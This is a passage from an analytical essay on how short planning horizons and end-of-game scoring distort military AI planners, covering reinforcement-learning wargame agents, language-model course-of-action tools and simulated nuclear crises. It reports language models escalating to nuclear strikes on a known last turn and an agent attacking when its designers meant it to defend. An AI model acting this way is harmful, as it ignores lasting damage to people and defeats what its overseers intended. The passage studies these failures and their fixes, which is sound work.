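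Leaving an item out of the score can also change behaviour during the fighting, as it did on the National Training Center map. Blue starts by defending Fort Irwin, and Dabholkar and colleagues removed the points for ground to encourage it to stay on the defensive. The trained agent instead pursued Red aggressively. It could gain points only by destroying Red units, not by holding the fort.

### Atlatl's last turn

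The discount factor of 0.93 in Atlatl gives an effective horizon of about 14 decisions. The agent moves one unit at a time, so with five units on a 5×5 board, 14 decisions cover roughly three of its ten turns. With twelve units on a 12×12 board, they cover little more than one of its 24 turns. The agent's average score fell from 225 on the smaller board to −909 on the larger one. The dissertation attributes this kind of decline to the growing number of possible situations, but covering fewer turns may also have contributed.

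Discounting can also change how agents fight. *On games and simulators* cites work by Boron and Darken, who trained agents to attack a stationary defender. By adjusting the discount factor, they could make the agents follow different principles of war, such as massing their forces.

Atlatl's training reward also has an end effect. A step on which the agent's score falls earns zero instead of a negative reward, so losses matter only because the agent's later gains are multiplied by the share of its original strength that remains. On the last turn there are no later gains, so the agent can move next to an enemy unit and take damage without losing any reward. The designers add a 25-point bonus at the end of the game, and according to the dissertation, research has shown that this discourages such moves. The formula does not make clear why, since it adds the bonus to every finished game, however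 the agent played its last turn. The ordinary game score, which the dissertation uses to compare trained agents, does subtract the losses.

In Atlatl, controlling the city throughout a game on a 5×5 board with one city would be worth 480 points, nearly five times as much as destroying a full-strength unit. A side keeps control after its unit leaves, until an enemy unit enters, so the agent can capture a city by passing through it without leaving a garrison. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) explains that these points represent all operations to seize and hold ground, and that users can easily change the scoring.

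### Air routes and the cost of longer episodes

RAND has studied a narrower problem for the US Air Force. *Understanding the Limits of Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters* (Scholl, Briggs and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI could plan a route for a group of aircraft through enemy airspace. AI typically did worse than conventional optimisation, which is designed for fixed, well-defined problems, but it could adapt better when the situation changed. The study recommends using reinforcement learning to respond quickly to new threats. Operators would review the routes and use the time gained to make better plans by their usual methods.

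Scholl and colleagues also warn that people who don't know mission planning might not recognise undesirable behaviour, and so be unable to write a suitable reward. They list reducing what the enemy learns about US forces as one benefit of good routes. This benefit comes mainly on later missions, so a score that stopped when the aircraft landed would need a separate term for it.

Longer episodes take longer to simulate, which slows training. The StarCraft II setup could simulate 12,800 battles a day, or 8 million training steps, but the agents needed more than 40 million steps, which is at least five days of training. If each battle lasts eight hours, also simulating the year after it at the same time step would increase the training time to about fifteen years. A designer could use much longer steps for the aftermath, but would still need to model what happens in it.

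When OpSim ranks plans for a staff, its criteria include some things that matter after a battle, such as casualties and the ammunition and fuel used. The reward for the OpSim learning agent leaves out ammunition and fuel, although the agent can observe how much it has used. The agent learned to fight with its most powerful vehicles and keep the vulnerable units back, which cut Blue losses to 0.4 units, from about 4 under a rule-based commander.

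### Plans written by a language model

COA-GPT produces candidate military plans, called courses of action. Goecks and Waytowich gave GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, a mission, a description of the terrain, a list of units and short extracts from military doctrine. The model returned a plan within seconds. A commander could comment on the plan and ask for a revision before the game engine carried it out.

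A prompted language model has no explicit reward when it plans. It writes text that its training has made likely to follow the prompt. A reviewer therefore has no discount factor or terminal state to inspect, and has to look for the model's horizon in the prompt, the planning template, the training and the rubric that people use to judge the plan.

COA-GPT is prompted for a plan to cross a river, destroy all hostile forces and "ultimately seize" an objective on the far side. The doctrine extracts cover manoeuvre, attack and defence. A model could still consider what happens after the objective is seized, but the prompt does not require this.

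The template requires each plan to be "acceptable", meaning that it balances cost and risk against the advantage gained. It sets no time limit on the costs, so a model could include damage that lasts for years. The model could also discuss the aftermath in the plan's introduction without changing any orders. The template requires a command for every friendly unit, but the model can choose only between moving while attacking and engaging a particular enemy unit. It can send a unit to a bridge and leave it there, but it can't order anyone to repair a pumping station or collect weapons.

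The effect of training is harder to examine. A model's training text includes histories of failed occupations as well as accounts of battles. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, and raters usually judge a plan by how it reads because they can't see what would have happened a year later.

Goecks and Waytowich tested five plans from each version of the system, running each plan through ten simulated battles, and judged them by the TigerClaw score and the casualties on each side. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of a human expert's average score, though Blue generally lost more units under COA-GPT's plans than under the expert's. Both rounds of feedback were about which units to send where.

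A rubric influences planning only when someone uses it to choose between plans, improve the prompt or train the model further. If a staff asked for fifty plans and kept the one with the highest TigerClaw score, the staff and the model together would be searching for a high score over the same horizon that the score covers.

### What is public about the tools in use

Maven Smart System is the best-known AI decision support system in the US military. It combines data from many sources, suggests options and automates some of the steps in carrying out a decision. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that it helped 20 people in the XVIII Airborne Corps do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and by early 2026 every US combatant command (a headquarters responsible for a region or a worldwide function) had licences.

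Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose similar tools for the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to plan a day's sorties. A faster cycle would not by itself shorten the planners' horizon, because the 72 hours are preparation time. The horizon would shrink if a tool chose each day's targets based only on that day's results.

Staffs have also used language models for work well above the tactical level. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, describes campaign planning at U.S. Forces Japan, where he is a Marine Corps planner. His team mostly used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet through Maven, on classified networks, to draft, summarise and reframe plans. The models repeatedly produced tidy accounts of the command's purpose, but each account favoured one of the command's roles at the expense of another. The planners eventually recommended that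 the commander keep three separate roles.

Denzel argues that a commander has to decide which objective matters most because the data can't determine it. He also warns that staffs may accept a plan because it is coherent and easy to brief. Those criteria are also a rubric, and a plan can meet them without anyone asking what happens after the fighting.

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises held at the US Army War College in July 2025 with Donovan, a system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a game set in the Pacific, Donovan recommended a plan that ignored limits on resources. The players discovered the flaw thirty minutes into the game, but one of them said, "The machine said it was okay," and still deferred to the plan.

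In the other exercise, students prepared a response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan did not appear in the scenario, the students' papers, or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models can't reason about situations without precedent, though they call their evidence anecdotal. That seems too strong a conclusion to draw from one exercise with a model that is now old. A simpler explanation is that the system worked from what people gave it. Such a system could also omit the aftermath of a war if nobody put it in the prompt.

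Less public information is available about how these tools' plans are judged. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that classification and the rapid spread of new systems limit what they know about current use. Denzel names language models that have helped with campaign planning but does not reproduce the prompts, so his account does not show what period the models were asked to consider.

### Whether tactical tools need a longer horizon

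A short horizon is arguably proper for the agents in TigerClaw and Atlatl, since they fight small battles. A battalion commander crossing a riverbed doesn't have to predict who will govern after the war, because higher headquarters has chosen the objective and can forbid attacks on a dam or a power station.

The objection is a good one. *Mastering the Digital Art of War* develops hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides the work in a similar way. A higher-level policy sets subtasks and lower-level policies carry them out, which can turn one long problem into a series of short ones. The lower-level policies can ignore what happens after their subtasks if the higher-level policy accounts for the state they leave behind. In TigerClaw, that would mean giving some value to the Blue units still able to hold the crossing when the larger force arrives.

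A short horizon is no longer appropriate at the operational level, where a staff turns national aims into a campaign and chooses targets across a whole theatre. In the US system, this usually means a joint task force or a combatant command. The same applies to a corps if it can choose targets whose loss will still be felt after the fighting ends. Above this level, political leaders may approve or reject the plan, but they are unlikely to recalculate the effects of each strike. The level of command is only a rough guide, because a battalion with the authority to demolish a bridge can also make a decision whose effects could last for years.

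By this standard, a short horizon suits RAND's air routes and the small battles in Atlatl, but not the air tasking cycle or the planning at U.S. Forces Japan. None of the published accounts describes a theatre headquarters choosing plans by a combat score like TigerClaw's, but that could happen if developers reuse existing scores, as Goecks and Waytowich did when they judged a language model's plans by a score written for reinforcement learning. Awarding points for entering a city may be good enough in a twenty-phase wargame, but not in a real campaign, where someone has to govern the city afterwards.

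Some earlier planning models covered more than the battle. In the late 2000s, the US defence research agency DARPA ran a programme, COMPOEX, which linked simulations of political, economic and social effects to help senior military and civilian leaders plan large campaigns. *On games and simulators* lists it among several earlier projects that were expensive to build and maintain because people had to add each new element by hand. The Army researchers turned to reinforcement learning partly to avoid that work, but they still had to write the reward by hand, and it covered only the battle.

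## Language models that are told when a crisis ends

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) compared how language models behaved in simulated nuclear crises with and without information in the prompt about when the crisis would end.

### Twenty-one simulated crises

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options described in words. Payne gave each option a value that the players couldn't see. A full-scale conventional assault had a value of 80, a single tactical nuclear strike 450, a threat to destroy the enemy's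 cities 850, and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

The player that escalates further on a turn generally gains territory, and a five-point lead wins the game immediately, which Payne calls a knockout. Nine games had no deadline in the scenario, although the players knew that play would stop after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12, 15 or 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

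| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Average action without a deadline | Average action with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 78 | 200 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 183 | 180 |

The wins exclude games that models played against themselves. GPT-5.2 was the only model whose average action changed much when there was a deadline. Its median highest action per game rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900 (between threatening cities and giving a final warning). It used nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline and in 17% of the others.

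Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Its median peak stayed at about 850, so the drop seems to come mostly from the change in GPT-5.2. Three of Claude's four losses were to GPT-5.2, which had lost all three of their games without a deadline.

Half of the deadline games finished within two turns of the deadline, and two of them ended on the last turn with a nuclear strike. In a contest for mining rights, GPT-5.2 was behind on turn 15 of 15. It wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", used a tactical nuclear weapon and won. In another game, Claude led by 3.98 points on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would only stage a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 instead threatened Claude's cities and won by a knockout. Claude's prompt included the same deadline, but Claude had interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness.

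### How much the results can support

Payne considers 21 games enough to identify major patterns but too few for robust statistics. By Fisher's exact test, if deadlines made no difference, GPT-5.2's wins would still be split at least this unevenly between the two conditions about 6% of the time. The figure for Claude is the same, but it isn't independent evidence, because the two models played each other in six games.

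GPT-5.2 also faced a different mix of opponents when there was a deadline. It played three of its four games without a deadline against Claude, the strongest player in that condition, but five of its eight deadline games against Gemini. Some of its improvement may therefore come from easier opponents, but that can't explain why it lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

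GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, both times because of a simulated accident. To represent accidents, Payne's simulation gives any action at a nuclear level a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the scale. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning (950) in one game and a series of tactical strikes (725) in the other, and accidents raised both to all-out war (1,000). Some of the paper's footnotes list all-out war as the model's own choice in these games, but a figure caption and the main text attribute it to the accident rule. Only Gemini chose all-out war, and it did so on turn 4 of a 15-turn game, which is too early to look like a response to the game's approaching end.

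The most serious limitation is that the scenario changed along with the deadline. The games without a deadline concerned an alliance's confidence in its leader or a rising power's challenge to an established one, while those with a deadline concerned mining rights, an expected nuclear attack, a threatened regime or a military standoff. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, although he thinks the models' consistency across scenarios points to the deadline.

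### Two explanations for GPT-5.2's change

One explanation is that actions on the last turn have no later consequences. If both sides use tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's game, each loses roughly 23% of its conventional forces that turn, but only territory decides the winner. Forces lost on the last turn therefore can't affect the result, and the opponent has no turn left to respond. The same end effect occurred in RAND's air games, where aircraft with no more missions to fly had no value.

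Two of the scenarios also describe defeat as final. In the mining scenario, there is no partial victory. In the regime scenario, losing means prison or execution for the leadership, and the prompt includes the words "all options must be considered". A model could respond to that wording on any turn, with or without a deadline. The losses in the other scenarios are also serious, but they are mostly of standing and allies.

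Payne's interpretation is closer to the second. He suggests that training on people's ratings gave GPT-5.2 a high threshold for escalation rather than an absolute prohibition, and that the certainty of defeat pushed it over that threshold. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

Some details of the games support the second explanation. On the last turn of the mining game, GPT-5.2 still listed retaliation as a risk, although no turns remained for the other side to retaliate, and judged certain defeat to be worse. When GPT-5.2 played itself without a deadline, the game ran to the 40-turn limit. One side was slowly losing territory and knew when play would stop, yet neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons.

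Other details support the first. Payne reports that in earlier rounds, where the simulation didn't enforce a deadline, GPT-5.2 stayed restrained even when it was told in the text that hesitating meant annihilation. He gives no figures for those rounds, although they come closest to the comparison needed. In the other game that reached turn 40, Claude announced a minor nuclear move and then threatened GPT-5.2's cities. The counts of knockouts and full-length games imply that this won the game on its last turn. But Claude's peak was exactly 850 in 10 of its 14 games, so a single threat on turn 40 is weak evidence of an end effect.

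### Experiments that change one thing at a time

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the last turn fixed and varied how well the player was doing. Nine models each advised a nuclear-armed country in the tenth and final round of a game against an opponent that couldn't retaliate. The first nine rounds were the same script every time, apart from the final shares of a contested resource. These are the launch rates of four of the models in English, from 30 runs of each version:

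| Model | Losing | Level | Already winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.2 launched whether or not it faced defeat, while Claude Opus 4.6 launched only when it was losing, so the explanation may differ between models. Every version was set in the last round, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done with more rounds to play. The prompt also told them that their leaders expected a win, and a launch won the game immediately, so they would have had a reason to launch in any round.

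These rates depend heavily on the setup. When Touchent gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the same prompt in Japanese, its launch rate in the level version fell from 93% to 17%. GPT-5.2 launched in every English run here, but it never chose all-out war in Payne's games.

Researchers can also keep a crisis much the same and change only how the prompt describes it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this by adding sentences that describe a threat as existential or mention a tactical or strategic nuclear strike. The same method could show how much the wording of Payne's scenarios matters when the deadline is held fixed.

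A third possibility is that the models escalate when somebody gives them a goal. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, in which AI players set their own aims and described their moves freely. The players found ways to avoid war, even after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and don't claim to know the cause. But Payne's mining scenario also specified what counted as winning, unlike the scenarios without a deadline.

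A better experiment would put the same model in the same losing position on turn 15, with the same goal and the same scripted history, and vary two sentences of the prompt:

| | Losing is a setback | Losing destroys the state |
|---|---|---|
| Play continues for 30 more turns | baseline | escalation here points to the wording |
| Play stops after this turn | escalation here points to the last turn | both causes are present |

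A last turn also removes any chance to recover, so a high rate in the bottom row wouldn't prove that the model escalated because later damage was left out of the score. To check, the researcher could add a version in which the model still gets no move after turn 15 but the score includes the damage done over the following year. If the model escalates less in that version, leaving out later damage was at least part of the reason.

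Running every version with the model ahead would also help, because a player that is ahead has no defeat to avoid but can still take advantage of a turn without consequences. Ten versions at 30 runs each would need 300 single decisions from each model, which would take less computing than playing out whole crises.

### Repeated games with a known end

Economists have long studied end dates with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the usual version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a known last round, defecting always scores more because there is no later round in which to punish it. Since both players will defect in the last round, they have no reason to cooperate in the one before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

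Cooperation can be the better choice when the game ends at random. Suppose the game continues after each round with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever. Cooperating throughout earns 3/(1 − δ) points on average, while defecting from the first round earns 5 + δ/(1 − δ), so cooperation earns more when δ is above one half.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) entered language models in tournaments of this game and told them the chance that a match would end after each round. The chance was 10%, 25% or 75%, and by this calculation a player should be willing to cooperate with such an opponent at the two lower chances but not at 75%. The models often discussed the horizon when explaining their moves, though that doesn't necessarily mean they calculated with it. In one match with a 25% chance of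 ending, Gemini gave that chance as a reason to seek points in the short term. But OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini kept cooperating at 75%. All the models tested are now old.

Newer models still differ widely in how they play the last round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 of them in games of ten rounds. Some defected in the last round, while others cooperated to the end, still writing about fairness. Among people, 10% to 20% usually cooperate in the last round of a finite prisoner's dilemma.

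*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found a different pattern in less capable models. The smaller ones tested played the same way with or without a fixed end. The largest reacted to being told that the game had a fixed end, but it didn't work backwards from the last round. For a model like this, a deadline may act as a cue that changes how it plays throughout the game, so an analyst who looked only at the final turns would miss part of the deadline's effect.

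*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports the result most relevant to war. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini played a repeated security dilemma, a game in which each side may attack because it fears that the other will attack first. When the models weren't told how long the game would last, they sometimes reasoned in favour of striking first as a precaution and sometimes in favour of cooperating. When the game had a finite horizon, every observed game ended in conflict. Because the experiment varied the horizon separately, it is better evidence than Payne's crises that a known end can cause escalation by itself. But the game is far simpler than a crisis, and standard theory predicts the same collapse of cooperation for any player that reasons backwards from the end.

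An experimenter also has to check that the models know when the game ends. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects its first version on this point. That version compared the models' cooperation with the prediction for a known last round, but nobody had told the models which round was the last. They kept cooperating at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 through round 15, which is reasonable in a game that might continue.

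### Earlier wargames and newer models

The best-known early study of language models in wargames is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for simulated countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated significantly at the start, and a 2025 follow-up found similar results for twelve later models. The 2024 study tested whether models tend to escalate at all and didn't compare a known length with an unknown one, so it can't show an end effect even if the models knew when the simulation would stop. An end effect would also appear late, so escalation at the start needs another explanation.

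Some of the 2026 studies include more recent models, but they vary factors other than the deadline. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) simulated a dispute over Greenland and found Claude Opus 4.7 the least escalatory model. Presenting the situation as a realistic attempt to acquire the island made the models more coercive, though Claude only slightly. Neither this study nor League and Dawson's repeats Payne's comparison of games with and without deadlines, so it is unclear whether a deadline would change the behavior of models from mid to late 2026 as it did GPT-5.2's.

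A military staff could run a version of the test on its own tools by submitting the same problem with and without a date and comparing the plans. Real planning prompts often contain a date, and many also say failure is unacceptable. A staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only on crises without a deadline would probably have concluded that the model was restrained.

### Businesses scored on their final balance

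Simulated crises last a few dozen turns at most, but some tests of AI agents simulate a year of running a business. If only the money at the end counts, an agent should behave rather like the fishery in an earlier section and, in the last weeks, stop investing and run down its stock.

The published results mostly concern other problems. *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which agents run a vending-machine business, traces failures to agents misreading their situation, for example by assuming that an order had already arrived. The agents then got stuck in irrelevant loops or gave up, and this could happen at any point in the year.

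In *CEO-Bench* (2026), an agent runs a company whose investments take time to pay off. The best run by Claude Fable 5 started with $1 million, fell to about $626,000 by day 30 as the agent spent on customers and products, and finished with $12.6 million. The agent could therefore accept early losses for later gains. But the balance would also rise if the agent stopped developing products in the final month, so the balance alone can't show whether the company was still healthy at the end. A researcher could test this by telling the agent in a second set of runs that the business will continue for another year, then comparing product development spending in the twelfth month between the two sets.

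## Giving a value to the situation left at the end

A planner neglects the aftermath because its score treats the final situation as worth zero. The most direct remedy is to replace that zero with a terminal value φ, a number that depends on the state in which the episode ends. Operations researchers call it salvage value, like the price a firm can get for a machine it no longer needs. The backward induction from the earlier section then starts from V₃₀(M, W) = φ(M, W). If φ rises with W, a working water pump has a positive shadow price from the first day of the campaign, although choosing φ is hard.

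### A charge for each surviving aircraft

The one-sided air campaign shows how accurate a terminal value has to be. Without one, the planner attacks enemy aircraft until ten days remain and then switches to ground support, which leaves 100 enemy aircraft on day 60. Suppose the designer subtracts s points for each enemy aircraft left at the end. Destroying an aircraft with T − t days left then saves T − t points during the campaign and s more at the end. Attacking is better while c(T − t + s) is greater than 1, so the planner switches when the time left falls below 1/c − s. With c = 0.1, a penalty of 5 moves the switch from ten days before the end to five, and a penalty of 10 eliminates the switch. In this example, a penalty of s points has the same effect on the plan as s extra days of scoring.

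Suppose the survivors really do harm for ten more days, at 1 point a day each, so that the true charge is 10.

| Charge per survivor | Enemy aircraft left on day 60 | Score, days 50 to 60 | Harm in the ten days after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | −1,000 | −1,000 |
| 5 | 50 | −125 | −500 | −625 |
| 10 | 0 | −500 | 0 | −500 |

With no charge, the planner loses 500 points, and setting the charge at half its true value recovers 375 of them. If h is the true harm per survivor and s is the charge per survivor, both between 0 and 10, the loss from using the wrong charge is 5(s − h)². Halving the error therefore cuts the loss to a quarter, and any positive charge below twice the true harm is better than none.

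A charge above that limit makes the plan worse. If the survivors stop flying after two days, the best plan scores −180 and a planner with no terminal value scores −200. A planner with a charge of 10 scores −500, because it spends the last ten days hunting aircraft that hardly matter. Walker (1995) warns more generally, in *Evaluating End Effects for Linear and Integer Programs Using Infinite-Horizon Linear Programming*, that a poorly chosen salvage value can distort a plan more than ignoring the future does.

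In the air campaign, a small error in the charge causes only a small error in the plan, because the planner can move its switch by an hour or a day. When the planner has to choose between whole plans, a small error either has no effect or changes the whole plan. Plan A, the quick and destructive plan from the earlier example, scores 140 points better than Plan B in combat and 1,500 points worse afterwards. A terminal value that counts a tenth of the later harm is enough to make the planner choose Plan B, but with one that counts a twentieth, it still chooses Plan A.

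Also, a term for aircraft in φ protects only the targets the aircraft would have hit. The same planner would still breach the dam on the last day. φ needs a term for everything that matters after the war, and the model has to track all of those things, so the modeller can no longer leave out the pumps.

### Weights taken from the battle itself

For forces that could go on fighting, Taylor found a natural way to set the weights. In his one-sided model, friendly riflemen fight a mixed enemy force of riflemen and grenadiers for a fixed time and choose which type to shoot at. Let a be the rate at which one friendly rifleman destroys a given type of enemy, and b the rate at which one enemy of that type kills friendly riflemen. With plenty of time left, the better target is the type with the higher a × b, because destroying it early spares the most lives. At the end, it is the type with the higher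 a multiplied by its weight in the final score. The best plan can switch targets only if these two rankings disagree.

Taylor shows that if the weights are proportional to the kill rate b, the rankings agree and the switch disappears. Suppose both types are equally easy to hit and a grenadier kills twice as fast as a rifleman. If a surviving grenadier counts as 0.8 in the final score and a surviving rifleman as 1, a planner with enough time starts with the grenadiers and turns to the riflemen near the end. With weights of 2 and 1, it fires at the grenadiers throughout. The kill rate is a proxy for the harm a survivor would do if the battle continued, so the designer can get the weights from the battle model without forecasting anything else.

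This sets only the relative value of two kinds of enemy. In the air campaign, the alternative to attacking enemy aircraft was ground support, which earns points directly, so the charge also had to be about right in absolute size. The same problem arises in choosing between an enemy battery and a city's power station. A power station also kills nobody, so weighting it by its kill rate would again give it a value of zero. Taylor's weights correct for the possibility that the battle goes on longer, but not for the different situation that peace would bring.

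### The formula as well as the weights

Taylor and Brown (1978), in *An Examination of the Effects of the Criterion Functional on Optimal Fire-Support Policies*, gave the same battle four different terminal values. Two infantry units advance for thirty minutes against two separate defending units, and the attackers' artillery can divide its fire between the defenders in any proportion. The objective depends only on the value assigned to the forces left when the infantry make contact and the artillery has to stop firing.

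One formula adds the ratios of attackers to defenders in the two places. Under this formula, the best plan is to fire every shell at the same defending unit for all thirty minutes. The ratio rises faster as the number of defenders shrinks, so each shell fired at that unit adds more than the last. Taylor and Brown compare this to a breakthrough, in which an attacker overwhelms one point on the front.

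The other three formulas value the total strength of the two sides, as a difference between survivors, a ratio of survivors or a ratio of losses. Under these formulas, the best plan may be to wear down one defending unit until the two defending units reach a certain ratio, and then split the fire between them, 45% to one and 55% to the other with Taylor and Brown's figures. The three formulas give identical plans if each defending unit's weight is proportional to the rate at which it destroys the attackers' value. When Taylor and Brown gave one unit twice its proportional weight, the plan gained a final phase with all the fire on that unit. In their numerical comparison, this phase lasted 7.93 minutes under the difference and 11.37 minutes under the ratio of survivors.

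These results assume perfect information about the enemy. Taylor and Brown compare only the plans, and don't calculate how badly the best plan under one formula scores under another, so we don't know how much the choice of formula matters. But a designer valuing a peace would face a similar choice. If the final score adds up the ratio of police to armed men in each of two provinces, the planner may put everything into one province and abandon the other. A score based on national totals might lead it to divide its effort. A designer who chose the first formula for convenience could unknowingly cause the planner to abandon the second province.

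### Learning the value from experience

A designer who can't write down a terminal value may be able to have the planner learn one. Many learning agents already estimate the value of each state. Pardo and colleagues correct for time-outs by bootstrapping from that estimate when an episode reaches its time limit, just as they would after any other step.

They tried this in the small grid world described earlier, where each episode lasts three steps and the time-aware agent went for the nearest goal or stood still. The corrected agent learned to head for the larger goal, worth 50 points, even from squares too far away to reach it in one episode. This worked because the episodes began on random squares. From episodes that began beside the large goal, the agent learned that a square next to it is worth 49. When another episode stopped on that square, the algorithm passed the value back to the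 square before it, which is worth −1 + 0.99 × 49, or about 47.5, and so on across the grid.

With the same correction, the simulated robot Hopper trained in episodes of only 200 steps and then hopped for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another task, a ball has to push a cube to one target after another. The agent trained in episodes of 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target, and then reached far more targets than a standard agent in tests of 1,000 steps.

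Hopping on step 201 is much like hopping on step 20, so the robot has been in the situation at the cut-off many times in the middle of other episodes. Day 31 of an air campaign may similarly resemble day 15, and bootstrapping should work there. But the first day of peace doesn't resemble any day of the fighting, so an agent trained only on combat has no experience from which to estimate that day's value.

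Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states when short episodes prevent an agent from exploring everything. A designer with a simulator of the aftermath could use this to save computing time by not simulating ten years of peace after every war. The designer could start one episode in the third month of peace and another in the fortieth, run each for a few weeks, and combine the values as in the grid world. The simulator would still have to model accurately how a peace develops.

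### Corrections from business and personnel planning

Firms have the same problem with less at stake. Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng (2001), in *Ending inventory valuation in multi-period production scheduling*, explain that managers plan production over short periods because long forecasts are inaccurate and take more computing. The resulting plan often runs the stock down to zero on the last day, and the firm later pays for extra production runs or runs out of goods. Giving the remaining stock a value is one remedy. Walker reviews five ways to handle what comes after the last period of a model:

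| Method | What it assumes about later periods | In a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Truncation | anything left over is worthless | the pumps have no value |
| Salvage value | each thing left over has a price fixed in advance | somebody prices a pump |
| Fixed end conditions | the final state must match a given one | a set number of pumps must be working |
| Primal equilibrium | later decisions follow a fixed pattern, such as steady growth | repair crews do the same work every month |
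| Dual equilibrium | later shadow prices follow a fixed pattern | a pump is worth the same every month, apart from discounting |

The last of these has the strongest theory behind it. Grinold (1974), in *Approximation of Optimal Solutions for Infinite Horizon Linear Programs*, a study for a US Navy research programme on personnel, divides an endless problem into its first T periods and everything afterwards. He estimates the value of the situation left after period T and adds it to the objective for the first T periods. Under fairly broad conditions, as T grows, the plans approach an optimal plan for the endless problem and errors in the estimated value matter less. Grinold (1983), in *Model Building Techniques for the Correction of End Effects in Multistage Convex Programs*, compares four methods and judges dual equilibrium the best, though not simple enough to be widely adopted easily.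 Murphy and Soyster (1986), in *End effects in capacity expansion models with finite horizons*, reply that the simpler primal method gives equivalent results in some situations.

Walker applied both equilibrium methods to a personnel model that the US Army was using and to course scheduling at the Defense Language Institute. A model that stops in year 20 leaves out the later service of a soldier who enlists in year 18, so its plan may recruit the wrong mix of people. The primal method gives an upper bound on the true minimum cost and the dual method gives a lower bound, so the gap between them limits how much the end of the model can affect the cost. Walker found plans guaranteed to be within 1% of the best with as little as twice the computation of the original problem.

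This is a good result, but an army recruits every year under roughly similar conditions, and each method Walker tested relies on some regularity of that kind. The same assumption appears in commercial software. Energy Exemplar's *LT Plan End Effects Method*, a manual page for a long-term planning tool, describes two settings. One ignores everything after the planning period, and the other, the default, assumes that the last year repeats forever. In a war model, the default would include a forecast of what follows that nobody made deliberately. If the model stopped during the fighting, the default would assume that the war never ends, and if it stopped a year after the ceasefire, it would assume that the destruction is permanent.

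### Planning far ahead and carrying out only the first part

End effects are concentrated in the last part of a long plan, so a planner can also avoid them by never executing that part. It executes only the first part and then plans again, a method called a rolling horizon. Slides by LINDO Systems, an optimisation software company, describe this method for production schedules.

Control engineers call their version model predictive control, and use it for tasks such as heating buildings. At each step, the controller:

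1. measures the current state;
2. forecasts conditions over the next H steps;
3. finds the cheapest sequence of actions for those steps;
4. carries out the first action, moves the window forward by one step and starts again.

Engineers often add a terminal cost for the state at the end of the window, so that planning over a short window can give results similar to planning over a longer one.

A rolling horizon helps only if the window is long enough. Suppose the air-campaign planner makes a new plan every morning for sixty days. With a ten-day window and no terminal cost, it never attacks enemy aircraft, because it chooses ground support when ten days remain, and every new plan starts with ten days remaining. It scores −30,000 over the sixty days. With an eleven-day window, it attacks enemy aircraft every day and scores −18,000, close to the −17,500 of the best sixty-day plan. A terminal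 cost of 5 per surviving enemy aircraft would give a six-day window the same result.

With a window of more than five days, the planner also does not breach the dam. Every plan includes a breach on its final day, but the planner replaces each plan before that day arrives. The danger returns if the end of the window becomes fixed, for example because both sides agree a ceasefire date and scoring ends there. The window then shrinks each morning, and the planner eventually reaches the final day.

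LINDO Systems also lists "nervousness" among the complications of such schedules, meaning that the plan can change a great deal with each revision. In a factory this wastes effort. In a military campaign, the planner might keep a bridge for relief convoys on Monday, schedule its demolition on Tuesday, and need it again on Wednesday.

### Testing whether the horizon matters

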